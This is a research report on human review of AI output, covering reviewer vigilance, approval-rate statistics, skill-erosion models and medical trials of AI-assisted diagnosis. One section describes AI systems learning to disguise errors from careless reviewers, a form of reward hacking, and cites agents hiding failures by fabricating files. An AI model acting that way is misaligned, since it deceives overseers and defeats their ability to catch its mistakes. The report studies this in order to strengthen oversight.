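The simulated AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, and the flawed recommendations in Qazi's trial were wrong half the time. A tool that people want to use is wrong much less often, and rarer errors are harder to catch, even for a reviewer whose skill is intact.

Vigilance decline, the fall in attention during long monitoring, is one reason reviewers miss the AI's mistakes. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. People still miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

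People can miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in laboratory studies can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

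*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two likely causes. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before deciding something is a target. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* attributes most of the effect to this stricter standard, because people's ability to tell targets from other items changes very little.

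A reviewer can miss more errors without becoming any worse at recognising them, as measured by the sensitivity index, d′. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 might check 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. If she flags anything mildly suspicious, she might catch 84% of the errors (about 17) and wrongly flag 16% of the correct outputs (about 155). If she flags only what looks clearly wrong, her d′ is still 2, but she catches 50% of the errors (10) and wrongly flags 2.3% of the correct outputs (about 22).

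The stricter standard may even be reasonable, because with it she misses about seven more errors but raises about 133 fewer false alarms. It is the better choice unless a missed error does roughly 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is often the case in medicine but may not be in routine office work. There, the reviewer's colleagues will complain about false alarms long before anyone discovers the errors she missed.

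A reviewer's detection rate can also fall while the system becomes safer. Suppose the AI used to be wrong in 100 of 1,000 outputs and the reviewer, using the looser standard, caught 84 of the errors and missed 16. Now the AI is wrong in only 20 of 1,000, and the reviewer, using the stricter standard, catches 10 and misses 10. Her detection rate has fallen from 84% to 50%, but fewer errors get through. An auditor who measured only the detection rate could mistake this for deskilling.

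*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) illustrates both points with real mammograms. Breast radiologists reread images from a Swedish screening programme, in a set where half of the women had cancer, and found 81% of the cancers. During routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had found 61% of them, with fewer false alarms. When the study's radiologists read the set again with an AI, they found only 75% of the cancers, but correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women instead of 67%. The AI made them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, raising their d′ from about 1.3 to about 1.8.

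A stricter standard may not explain the whole low-prevalence effect. It should reduce false alarms as well as detections, but *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports more misses for rare targets with no change in false alarms. Most of this research also involves searching pictures. It is uncertain whether the effect is as strong for someone who reads code or legal drafts, although the programmers' quick loss of alertness suggests a similar effect.

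*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians become less able to notice its rare failures. *Transparent systems, opaque results* says that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but not as much as its reliability warrants. These findings are compatible, because a reviewer can overrule a very good AI too often when it is right and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

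Targets remain rare even after an AI removes the easy cases. Jeremy Wolfe, a visual search researcher at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have cancer. If an AI removed half of the cases from the radiologists' list, the share among the rest would rise to only 0.8%. In Wolfe's experiments, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only measure that helped people find rare targets was inserting bursts of frequent ones with feedback, much as an employer might plant errors. It also led to more false alarms.

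### Why a high approval rate proves little

Few organisations run experiments like these on their own reviewers. What they usually have is a log of decisions, and the easiest figure to take from it is the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers approved. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its work, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. The table shows this for 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

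| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches half of the errors | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Rejects 2% of outputs at random | 0 or 1 | About 20 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who rejects outputs at random have the same approval rate. In general, the rate depends on three quantities:

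approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − h)

The log shows only the overall rejection rate, eh + (1 − e)f, where e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. Even if she never rejects correct work, an approval rate of 99% could mean that the AI is wrong 1% of the time and she catches every error. It could also mean that the AI is wrong 10% of the time and she catches one error in ten, in which case 9% of all outputs are both wrong and approved. A manager who treats the 99% as a measure of the AI's quality is assuming that the reviewer catches its errors.

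The problem grows as the AI improves. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, perfect review makes the final results a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than no review.

Anthropic's approval figures for Claude Code are ambiguous. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, and the company suggests that many of them click without reading. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently read some of them. But a user may reject a harmless plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants. Only the planted commands showed how seldom people stopped something they should have stopped, because Anthropic knew in advance that those commands should be rejected.

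## How could weaker skill become a lasting reason to remove reviewers?

Managers seldom know how many errors their reviewers miss, but they do know what reviewers cost. A simple rule for a company that wants to save money is to keep a reviewer if

number of cases × AI's error rate × detection rate × value of a caught error > cost of the reviewer

Suppose an AI processes 10,000 insurance claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of these errors, each catch saves the company $500, and she costs $50,000 a year. Her 120 catches are worth $60,000, so the company keeps her. Either a loss of skill or a better AI could reverse that decision:

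| Situation | AI's error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 60% | 120 | $60,000 | Keep |
| The reviewer loses skill | 2% | 45% | 90 | $45,000 | Remove |
| The AI improves | 1.5% | 60% | 90 | $45,000 | Remove |
| The AI gets worse again after her skill has decayed | 2% | 30% | 60 | $30,000 | Do not rehire |

A company's records might show that a reviewer made 120 corrections one year and 90 the next. The records would look the same whether she had lost skill or the AI had improved, but the number of errors she missed would have risen from 80 to 110 in the first case and fallen from 80 to 60 in the second. A manager who removes her because corrections fell would do so in either case.

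The last row of the table shows the ratchet. Suppose the company removed the reviewer because the AI had improved, and she then spent several years without checking claims. A new kind of claim pushes the AI's error rate back up to 2%. With her old skill, her reviews would be worth $60,000 again, and the company would rehire her. But the company doesn't rehire her, because she now catches only 30% of the errors.

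At these prices, a reviewer has to catch 100 errors a year to pay for herself. If she catches 60% of errors, the AI has to be wrong more than about 1.7% of the time for her to reach that number, and if she catches 30%, it has to be wrong more than 3.3% of the time. Between those two error rates, whether the company has a reviewer depends on whether her skill has already decayed. The more it decays, the higher the AI's error rate has to be before the company brings her back.

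Lost skill is responsible for a removal if the reviewer would still be worth keeping had her skill not eroded. In the example, the test is to restore the detection rate to 60% and change nothing else. If the reviewer has lost skill, her value goes back up to $60,000, so the loss of skill led to her removal. If instead the AI has improved, her value stays at $45,000, and the company would have removed her anyway. When the AI later gets worse, the loss of skill explains why she does not return, even though she left because the AI had improved.

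Sometimes a company removes a reviewer only because the AI has improved and her skill has also declined. If the AI's error rate falls to 1.8% and her detection rate falls to 52%, she is worth $46,800 and loses her job, though either change alone would have left her worth more than she costs. Applying the test to a real company requires knowing how well its reviewers did before the AI arrived, or how well similar people who never worked with it do, and few companies have measured either.

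This simplified rule leaves out the cost of false alarms and any legal duty to keep a reviewer, and it treats every error as equally expensive. An organisation that keeps a reviewer mainly to prevent one rare disaster should assign a much higher value to catching the error that would cause it.

### What would keep the company from going back

When the detection rate drops to 45%, the company in the example could retrain the reviewer instead of removing her. This would be worthwhile if it restored her skill for less than $10,000 a year. The accounting firm that gave up its software chose compulsory training when it discovered how much its staff had forgotten. A company could also hire an experienced reviewer from elsewhere, unless reviewers' skill has declined across the whole profession.

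Even rehiring the reviewer whose skills have weakened may eventually pay off. If she catches 30% of errors in her first year back and 60% after that, the company loses $20,000 in the first year and gains $10,000 in each later one, so it breaks even after three years. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has no financial reason to rehire her, even though the company would benefit in the long run.

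*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes this conflict with Caosun and Aral's term "augmentation trap", in which AI leaves a worker worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without it. In their model, this happens when whoever decides how much to use AI looks less far ahead than the worker, or when the firm ignores what her skill is worth to her. *The Capability Transfer* applies the idea to whole organisations. In its simulations without apprenticeships, the savings a manager can see are more than ten times the measurable cost of the lost ability to adapt. The organisation does not record that loss in any account, so a manager who overlooks it has not miscalculated.

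A person who looks further ahead may choose to build skill instead of relying on AI. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, modelled this choice with made-up numbers. In their model, a low-skilled worker does best by doing training tasks by hand. Handing the tasks to the AI pays 50% more immediately, but skilled workers later earn far more on unfamiliar problems.

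The company also has to notice that the AI has got worse. While it employed a reviewer, her corrections gave it at least a rough count of the AI's errors. Once she has gone, the company learns of errors only when a customer complains or an auditor finds them, so it may never reconsider its decision to remove her.

### How dependence can outlast the AI's advantage

The formal model closest to this example is about people who choose whether to use AI for their own work, not about reviewers. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, imagines a large population in which each person works either alone or with AI. Working alone earns a person her own skill, s, which lies between 0 and 1. Working with AI earns a fixed benefit, b, whatever her skill. Skill then changes at these rates:

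- **working alone:** λ(1 − s), so that it rises towards 1
- **working with AI:** −λs, so that it falls towards 0

From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and is more likely to copy that colleague's way of working if the colleague earns more. People do not foresee how well they would do after switching. Someone who has relied on AI for years may copy a skilled colleague who does well without it, and then earn much less because their own skill has gone.

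A population can keep relying on AI under conditions that would not have led it to start. Experts move to AI only if b is greater than 1, meaning that AI-assisted work beats expert work. Once everyone relies on AI, b can fall far below 1 without anyone going back for long. A person who tries working alone starts with almost no skill and has to become good enough for others to copy before she gives up. Her way of working spreads only if she wins over more than one other person, on average, before returning to AI. In one version of the model, this requires b to fall below 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, b has to fall only below 0.49.

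A short period of very cheap AI could leave people dependent on it even after the price goes back up. Lambiotte compares the lost skill to a switching cost, like the fee for leaving a phone contract early, but one that grows the longer someone uses AI.

How far the benefit has to fall before people go back depends on how fast they relearn, not on how fast they forget. This is mildly encouraging, because the early typing experiments found that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A reviewer who used to be good might therefore recover her skill faster than she would in a model where she learns at a beginner's pace.

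Lambiotte also finds that two populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can end up in opposite states. The outcome depends on the skill of those who still work without AI, since others might copy them. This suggests that an organisation could return to working without AI more easily if it kept a few people in full practice than if it let everyone's skills decline equally.

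The model has no employers who could hire an expert or order staff to retrain. In it, AI-assisted work is equally good whether an expert or a novice uses the AI, so a reviewer adds nothing. The model shows that eroded skill can be enough to keep people from going back to working without AI, but an organisation has more ways to do so than the people in the model have.

### When a better checker leaves weaker people

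Reviewers often have a second automated tool that helps them look for mistakes in the AI's work. For example, a software company might run each AI-written change through an analysis service before an engineer reads it. Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to study how the engineers' skill changes as this second tool, the checker, gets better.

They measure how well people and checker together tell errors from correct work with the sensitivity index, d′. Its square is a sum of three parts:

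d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's evidence

The baseline is what people without special training could notice. The parts can be added because, in the model, they are independent sources of information about the same error. If the checker fails, its part drops to zero and the people have only the other parts to rely on.

Extra skill is worth less when the checker is good, because the team has little left to catch. By this formula, if a team has a baseline of 0.25 and a skill of 2.46 and wrongly flags 5% of correct work, one more unit of skill raises its detection rate by about 11 percentage points without a checker. The gain falls to about 7 points with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and to about 0.1 points with an excellent one that contributes 16. An organisation that pays for training and practice will therefore buy less of both as the checker improves.

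This result holds if reviewers wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of correct work. If they must keep wrongful flags below that rate, skill and a better checker can make each other more valuable, because a team that catches few errors may need a lot of evidence before it can flag anything. Even then, the result holds once the checker catches at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence. The result also depends on human skill being useful while the checker is working. If people mattered only when the checker failed, improving it would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The result could also fail where experts get more out of the tool than novices do, which the simple sum rules out.

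Gan and Gan then simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has had a long spell in which the checker worked, and then it breaks down:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
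| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives its staff a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without the training would catch.

These figures come from a simulation, not a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose its settings for illustration, including a loss of 15% of skill per period. The simulated decision makers foresee exactly how much skill their staff will lose and bear the full cost of every missed error. They let the skill decline because keeping it costs more than it saves. Over a long simulated run that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During breakdowns alone, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%.

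An organisation that bears only part of the harm from missed errors has a further reason to maintain less skill among its staff. If the organisation with the middle checker bears 30% of that harm, its staff catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

The simulation does not produce a ratchet. Organisations start retraining as soon as the checker fails, which shrinks the gap between the best-equipped and worst-equipped from more than 50 percentage points to about 6 within ten periods. They also have more reason to train during a breakdown, because one bad period makes another more likely. In the version with the middle checker, a first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much then as while the checker works. But this recovery assumes that somebody notices the failure and that the organisation still has staff to retrain. If nobody noticed, retraining would not begin,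 and a company that had dismissed its reviewers would recover more slowly.

The order of events also differs from that in the claimed loop. Here, the better checker comes first, and the organisation then lets the skill fade because it has become less useful. The organisation would make the same decision even if its expert had lost no skill, since keeping her in practice would still cost more than it saved.

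Organisations that expect to retrain people after a failure face a problem of timing. Suppose that a team needs a skill of 1 to catch enough errors, that it loses 10% of its skill each period, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts at exactly 1 drops to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay above 1 throughout, it has to start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

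So it needs about 37% more skill on the day the checker fails than the job requires. In general, the starting skill has to be the required skill divided by s^(d−1), where s is the share of skill that survives each period and d is the delay in periods. These numbers are also hypothetical. The reserve can be smaller if new people are already in training, if checking by hand during the breakdown keeps skills up, or if the work can wait.

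The team could also flag more of the work. If the organisation with the best checker let its staff wrongly flag 20% of correct work during a breakdown instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors rather than 21.5%, with no additional skill. It could instead keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors at any time without increasing false alarms. That would add about 15% to its costs. Organisations with weaker checkers already have enough skill, so they would have no extra costs.

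### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Firms could also keep some of their workers skilled and let the others' skills decline. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much of an AI's work to route through a human, either for review or as hands-on work. The paper calls this engagement. In the model, the worker is less accurate than the AI but has to take over completely whenever the AI fails.

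While the AI is working, the share of tasks done correctly is

α + δh(s − α)

where α is the AI's own share, s is the worker's, h is her engagement from 0 to 1, and δ is how much influence she has. If the AI gets 90% of tasks right, the worker would get 60% right alone and δ is 0.5, then engaging her fully brings the result down to 75%. When the AI fails, the result is simply s. Engagement therefore lowers output today and can pay off only by improving her skill for later:

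next skill = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is how fast she learns and γ is how fast she forgets. Her skill stays the same when the share of work routed through her is h = γ/(φπ + γ). With the learning and forgetting rates that Singh and colleagues use in two of their examples (0.5 and 0.3), the firm has to route 57% of the work through her if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI gives her less practice from failures, so the firm has to deliberately involve her in more of the work to maintain her skill.

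A firm whose workers cannot leave engages the least skilled workers most, because they gain the most from practice and improving their skill adds less to their wages. This decision depends on how often the AI will fail in future, since that is when the firm will need the worker, and not on how good the AI will be when it works.

When workers can move between firms, the pattern can reverse. Skilled workers prefer jobs where they keep improving, so firms may compete for them by giving them more of the work. But if workers care little about improving, each firm invests less in their skills than it would if they had to stay, because a rival can hire the people it has trained. In one example with two identical firms, one builds its workers' skills and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other builds none, benefits when skilled workers move, and earns 7.73.

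That example makes hiring an experienced reviewer from elsewhere a less reliable option for the company in the insurance case. Such hiring works only if another firm has kept paying for people to practise, and every firm would rather leave that to a competitor.

The model is less useful for judging whether firms will remove reviewers. Singh and colleagues assume that employing a less accurate worker is always profitable, so the firm never considers letting her go. They also assume that her involvement can only make a working AI's results worse. But a reviewer who would do badly alone can still improve those results if she catches some of the AI's mistakes and leaves the rest of its work unchanged. The second assumption has some support, since they cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Still, the model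 can't be used as evidence that review makes a working AI's results worse, because it assumes this.

The model's treatment of skill is also questionable. A worker at or above the AI's level keeps her skill however little she practises, which is hard to reconcile with the experienced 747 pilots who struggled to navigate. Below that level, less skilled workers lose more skill, although they have less to lose. The model also covers only two periods, in which the AI never gets worse, so it cannot show whether a firm would rebuild skill after letting it decline.

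### A threshold for collapse

The boldest claim about irreversibility comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. In their model, people who lose skill hand over more work to AI and so lose more skill. Two equations describe this:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill and K is the AI's ability, both on the same scale from 0 to 1. D is the share of tasks that people delegate, also between 0 and 1. The Greek letters have different meanings than in the previous model.

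In the first equation, people learn by doing the tasks they have not delegated, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε means that people with no skill can still learn a little. The last term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate more (D̄ is the average level of delegation).

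The equations have two stable outcomes. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, they delegate everything and have no skill left. Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people with some random variation and found that average skill dropped steeply around a critical threshold, which they put at an AI ability of about 0.85. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at an ability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95.

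Park and colleagues state that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model. It also seems to depend heavily on the simulated people's starting skill, which averages 0.8, just below the claimed threshold of 0.85. The model has people delegate more when the AI is better than they are. When the researchers solved the equations from a starting skill of 0.95, without random variation, skill did not collapse for any AI ability below 1. They attribute the lower threshold to random variation pushing people into collapse, which may be part of the explanation. But a profession of experts could have a threshold much higher than 0.85, or none below the point where the AI matches them.

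The fit to real data does not settle this. For each of four fields, the researchers chose the rate of forgetting that reproduces a single measured decline, and when the rate is adjustable, the model can match almost any such decline. One of the four declines is the Polish colonoscopy result, which they attribute entirely to forgetting. They also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close (R² = 0.946), but many other things changed in those schools, and a gradual decline in scores is not evidence of a sudden collapse.

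The claim that recovery would take centuries is even weaker. The supplement gives a time of about 2,000 units for skill to climb from zero to half its maximum after people stop using AI completely, while the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. Solving the first equation with the paper's settings gives about 92. The figure of 2,000 is how long a full recovery would take if people kept learning at their initial, very slow rate, but in the equation they learn faster as their skill returns. A recovery time of 92 is slow, but the simulations run for 200 steps, so the loss of skill is hardly irreversible.

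Delegation can last in this model. If the AI stays available and people have no skill left, they have no immediate reason to start doing the work themselves, even though they could relearn it in time by doing so. Requiring some practice helps only partly. With an AI ability of 0.90, doing a fifth of the work without AI roughly doubles people's final skill, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still far below where they began.

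The four models also differ in how far ahead people look, which probably explains much of the difference in whether lost skill comes back. In Lambiotte's model and in Park's, people respond to what works best now, and they can get stuck. In the other two, organisations anticipate the loss of skill and decide how much to accept, and Gan and Gan's organisations rebuild it when the checker fails. Real managers, such as those at the accounting firm, are in between. None of the models includes a manager who dismisses a reviewer because of her poor record, so that part of the loop still depends on the simple rule.

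### When approvals train the AI

A reviewer can also become less effective because the AI changes. In the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, developers want the AI to act correctly but can measure only whether a person approved. Once reviewers approve without reading, training rewards the AI for work they approve, whether or not it is correct.

An example shows how this could affect the removal rule. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors a month. Fifty are obvious, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The other 50 are plausible because they appear in confident, well-written output, and she catches 20% of those, so she catches half of all errors. Training then discourages whatever she rejects, and the AI makes 80% fewer obvious errors but only 20% fewer plausible ones. It now makes 50 errors a month, 10 obvious and 40 plausible, and she catches 16 of them. Her detection rate has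 dropped from 50% to 32%, although she is as skilled as before.

In this case the training does some good by reducing the number of errors that get through from 50 to 34. But the reviewer now catches a third as many errors as before, so under the removal rule she may no longer be worth her cost. The test of a reviewer with uneroded skill would show that lost skill was not the reason.

The outcome is worse if the AI learns to disguise its errors instead of avoiding them. If plausible errors replaced the 40 obvious ones that disappeared, the AI would still make 100 errors a month. The reviewer would catch 26, and 74 would get through, compared with 50 before the training. Recorded rejections would fall in both cases, and a developer could easily mistake that for progress.

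This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In this case, the AI exploits the weakness of the human judge. They also cite research in which AI agents hid failures from users by making up files or replacing sources they could not reach. An agent that could predict what a reviewer was unlikely to inspect might choose its explanations or timing accordingly.

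They call this a potential loop but do not measure it. The evidence they cite covers separate parts of it. People prefer and trust AI systems that agree with them too readily, and give good ratings to some conversations that leave them with a less accurate view of the world. None of the cited studies follows a system through several rounds of training on careless approvals to see whether its errors become harder to catch.

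Careless approvals do the most damage where developers treat them as proof of good work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Some developers now rely less on human feedback and more on AI systems to judge training examples. That would reduce the influence of tired reviewers, but it would also give alert reviewers fewer chances to correct the AI.

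## Why have organizations actually removed human reviewers?

Managers who want to remove their reviewers can cite experiments in which an AI working alone did better than people working with it. If a reviewer makes the AI's results worse, an organisation has grounds to remove her whether or not she has lost any skill. This is an alternative explanation to the fourth link of the loop, the claim that organisations use weak review to justify removing reviewers, and it doesn't depend on deskilling.

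### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

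The result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, losing skill at the task would make someone a worse reviewer, which is the third link of the loop.

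A reviewer can also start to do harm without changing at all. Suppose that she can overturn the AI's answers, and that she always supplies the right answer when she overturns a wrong one. She improves the results only if

AI's error rate × detection rate > (1 − AI's error rate) × share of correct answers she wrongly overturns

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors, she corrects more errors than she introduces as long as she overturns fewer than 4.4% of its correct answers. If the AI improves to being wrong only 1% of the time and she still catches 40% of its errors, that limit drops to 0.4%. A reviewer who overturns 2% of correct answers would therefore reduce total errors in the first case and increase them in the second. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so it would undervalue a reviewer who makes many needless corrections but prevents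 a death.

A much-cited medical trial seems to support removing human reviewers even more strongly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

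But the doctors in this trial wrote their own diagnoses and could ask GPT-4 for help, whereas a reviewer starts from the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had to write their own.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a similar trial with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on where they disagreed. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered alone first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from the doctors who used it. A better way of working together apparently closed much of the gap, but the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers, too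 few to rule out a modest advantage for the AI.

Newer trials mostly confirm that AI helps doctors, but that doctors with AI don't outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a follow-up to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that tested treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports a large gap in a study of rare diseases, where the AI alone handled 21.3% of cases correctly from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for doctors with the AI and 0.8% for doctors without it.

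*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 101 general doctors on questions that such doctors send to specialists. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than they did without AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good advice from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the AI's. The doctors therefore knew things the AI had missed, so the trial supports combining the two better as well as relying on the AI.

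An organization can let the AI make the final decision and still use human input. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports a test with 11 radiologists, who had a balanced accuracy (a score that gives equal weight to both kinds of case) of 69.8% alone and 74.3% with an AI's help. The AI scored 82.4% alone and 84.1% with the radiologists' input. The AI's gain was small, but it suggests that someone who should not make the final decision may still contribute something useful.

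### Had the people in these experiments already lost skill?

Lost skill could have biased these comparisons towards the AI only if the participants had already been using AI for some time. In Goh's trial, in late 2023, 29 of the 50 doctors had never used a language model or used one less than once a month, and only eight used one every week. The more frequent users seemed to gain more from GPT-4 (5 points, compared with no gain for the others). One would expect the opposite if using AI had damaged their ability to judge its advice, but with so few doctors, the difference could be chance.

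The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis mostly gave people too little experience with the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 74 papers in that meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

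Doctors in the later trials had used AI more. In Everett's trial, held in the winter of 2024–25, about four in ten doctors used generative AI frequently. Doctors in that trial scored 75% unaided, close to the 74% in Goh's trial, which used the same kind of cases and scoring. These scores show no sign of a decline, although the trials tested different doctors and one score is a mean and the other a median. In the NOHARM trial, 47 of the 101 doctors used AI daily or often, and only two had never used it. Lost skill could have affected the NOHARM result, but the researchers had no earlier scores to compare. As AI use spreads, researchers will find it harder to recruit doctors whose unaided skill AI cannot have affected.

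Hospital records cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system began introducing software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the software reported, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right or stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, and the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

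A manager could also use these records against the radiologists. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have dissolved other clots. Even if all of those diagnoses were wrong, the figure would not show that the radiologists had become less accurate, because nobody compared it with their accuracy before the software arrived.

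### What organisations said when they cut review

Breast screening has some of the best evidence for reducing human review. In Sweden, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI estimated each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read her images, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary double reading among nearly 106,000 women. The trial mainly measured how many women developed cancers that screening had missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no more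 false alarms.

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If every woman had had one reader instead of two, the workload would have fallen by 50%, so close to nine in ten women in the AI group must have had a single reader. The university says that breast radiologists are in short supply and that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method.

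Other countries have similar motives. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norway's screening programme, describes double reading as a strain on scarce radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage in Germany. England is still gathering evidence, and in November 2026 it launched a three-year trial that should include nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

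The Swedish method keeps at least one radiologist on every case, but there is already evidence for reducing radiologists' role further. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus an AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. The AI alone found 98% as many as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%), which also counted as no worse. But when two radiologists read the same image, their disagreements show what each misses. A hospital that drops the second reader loses this check on the first, just as that radiologist starts working with AI.

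Utah plans to remove doctors altogether from the decision to renew routine prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses. In January 2026 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology start-up whose AI renews these prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). State and federal laws do not allow an AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

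Utah's reasons are mostly about workload and access. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that automating renewals could reduce clinicians' work, help patients stay on their medicines and make care easier to get. The department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* also cites lower costs as a reason. Doctronic says that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026).

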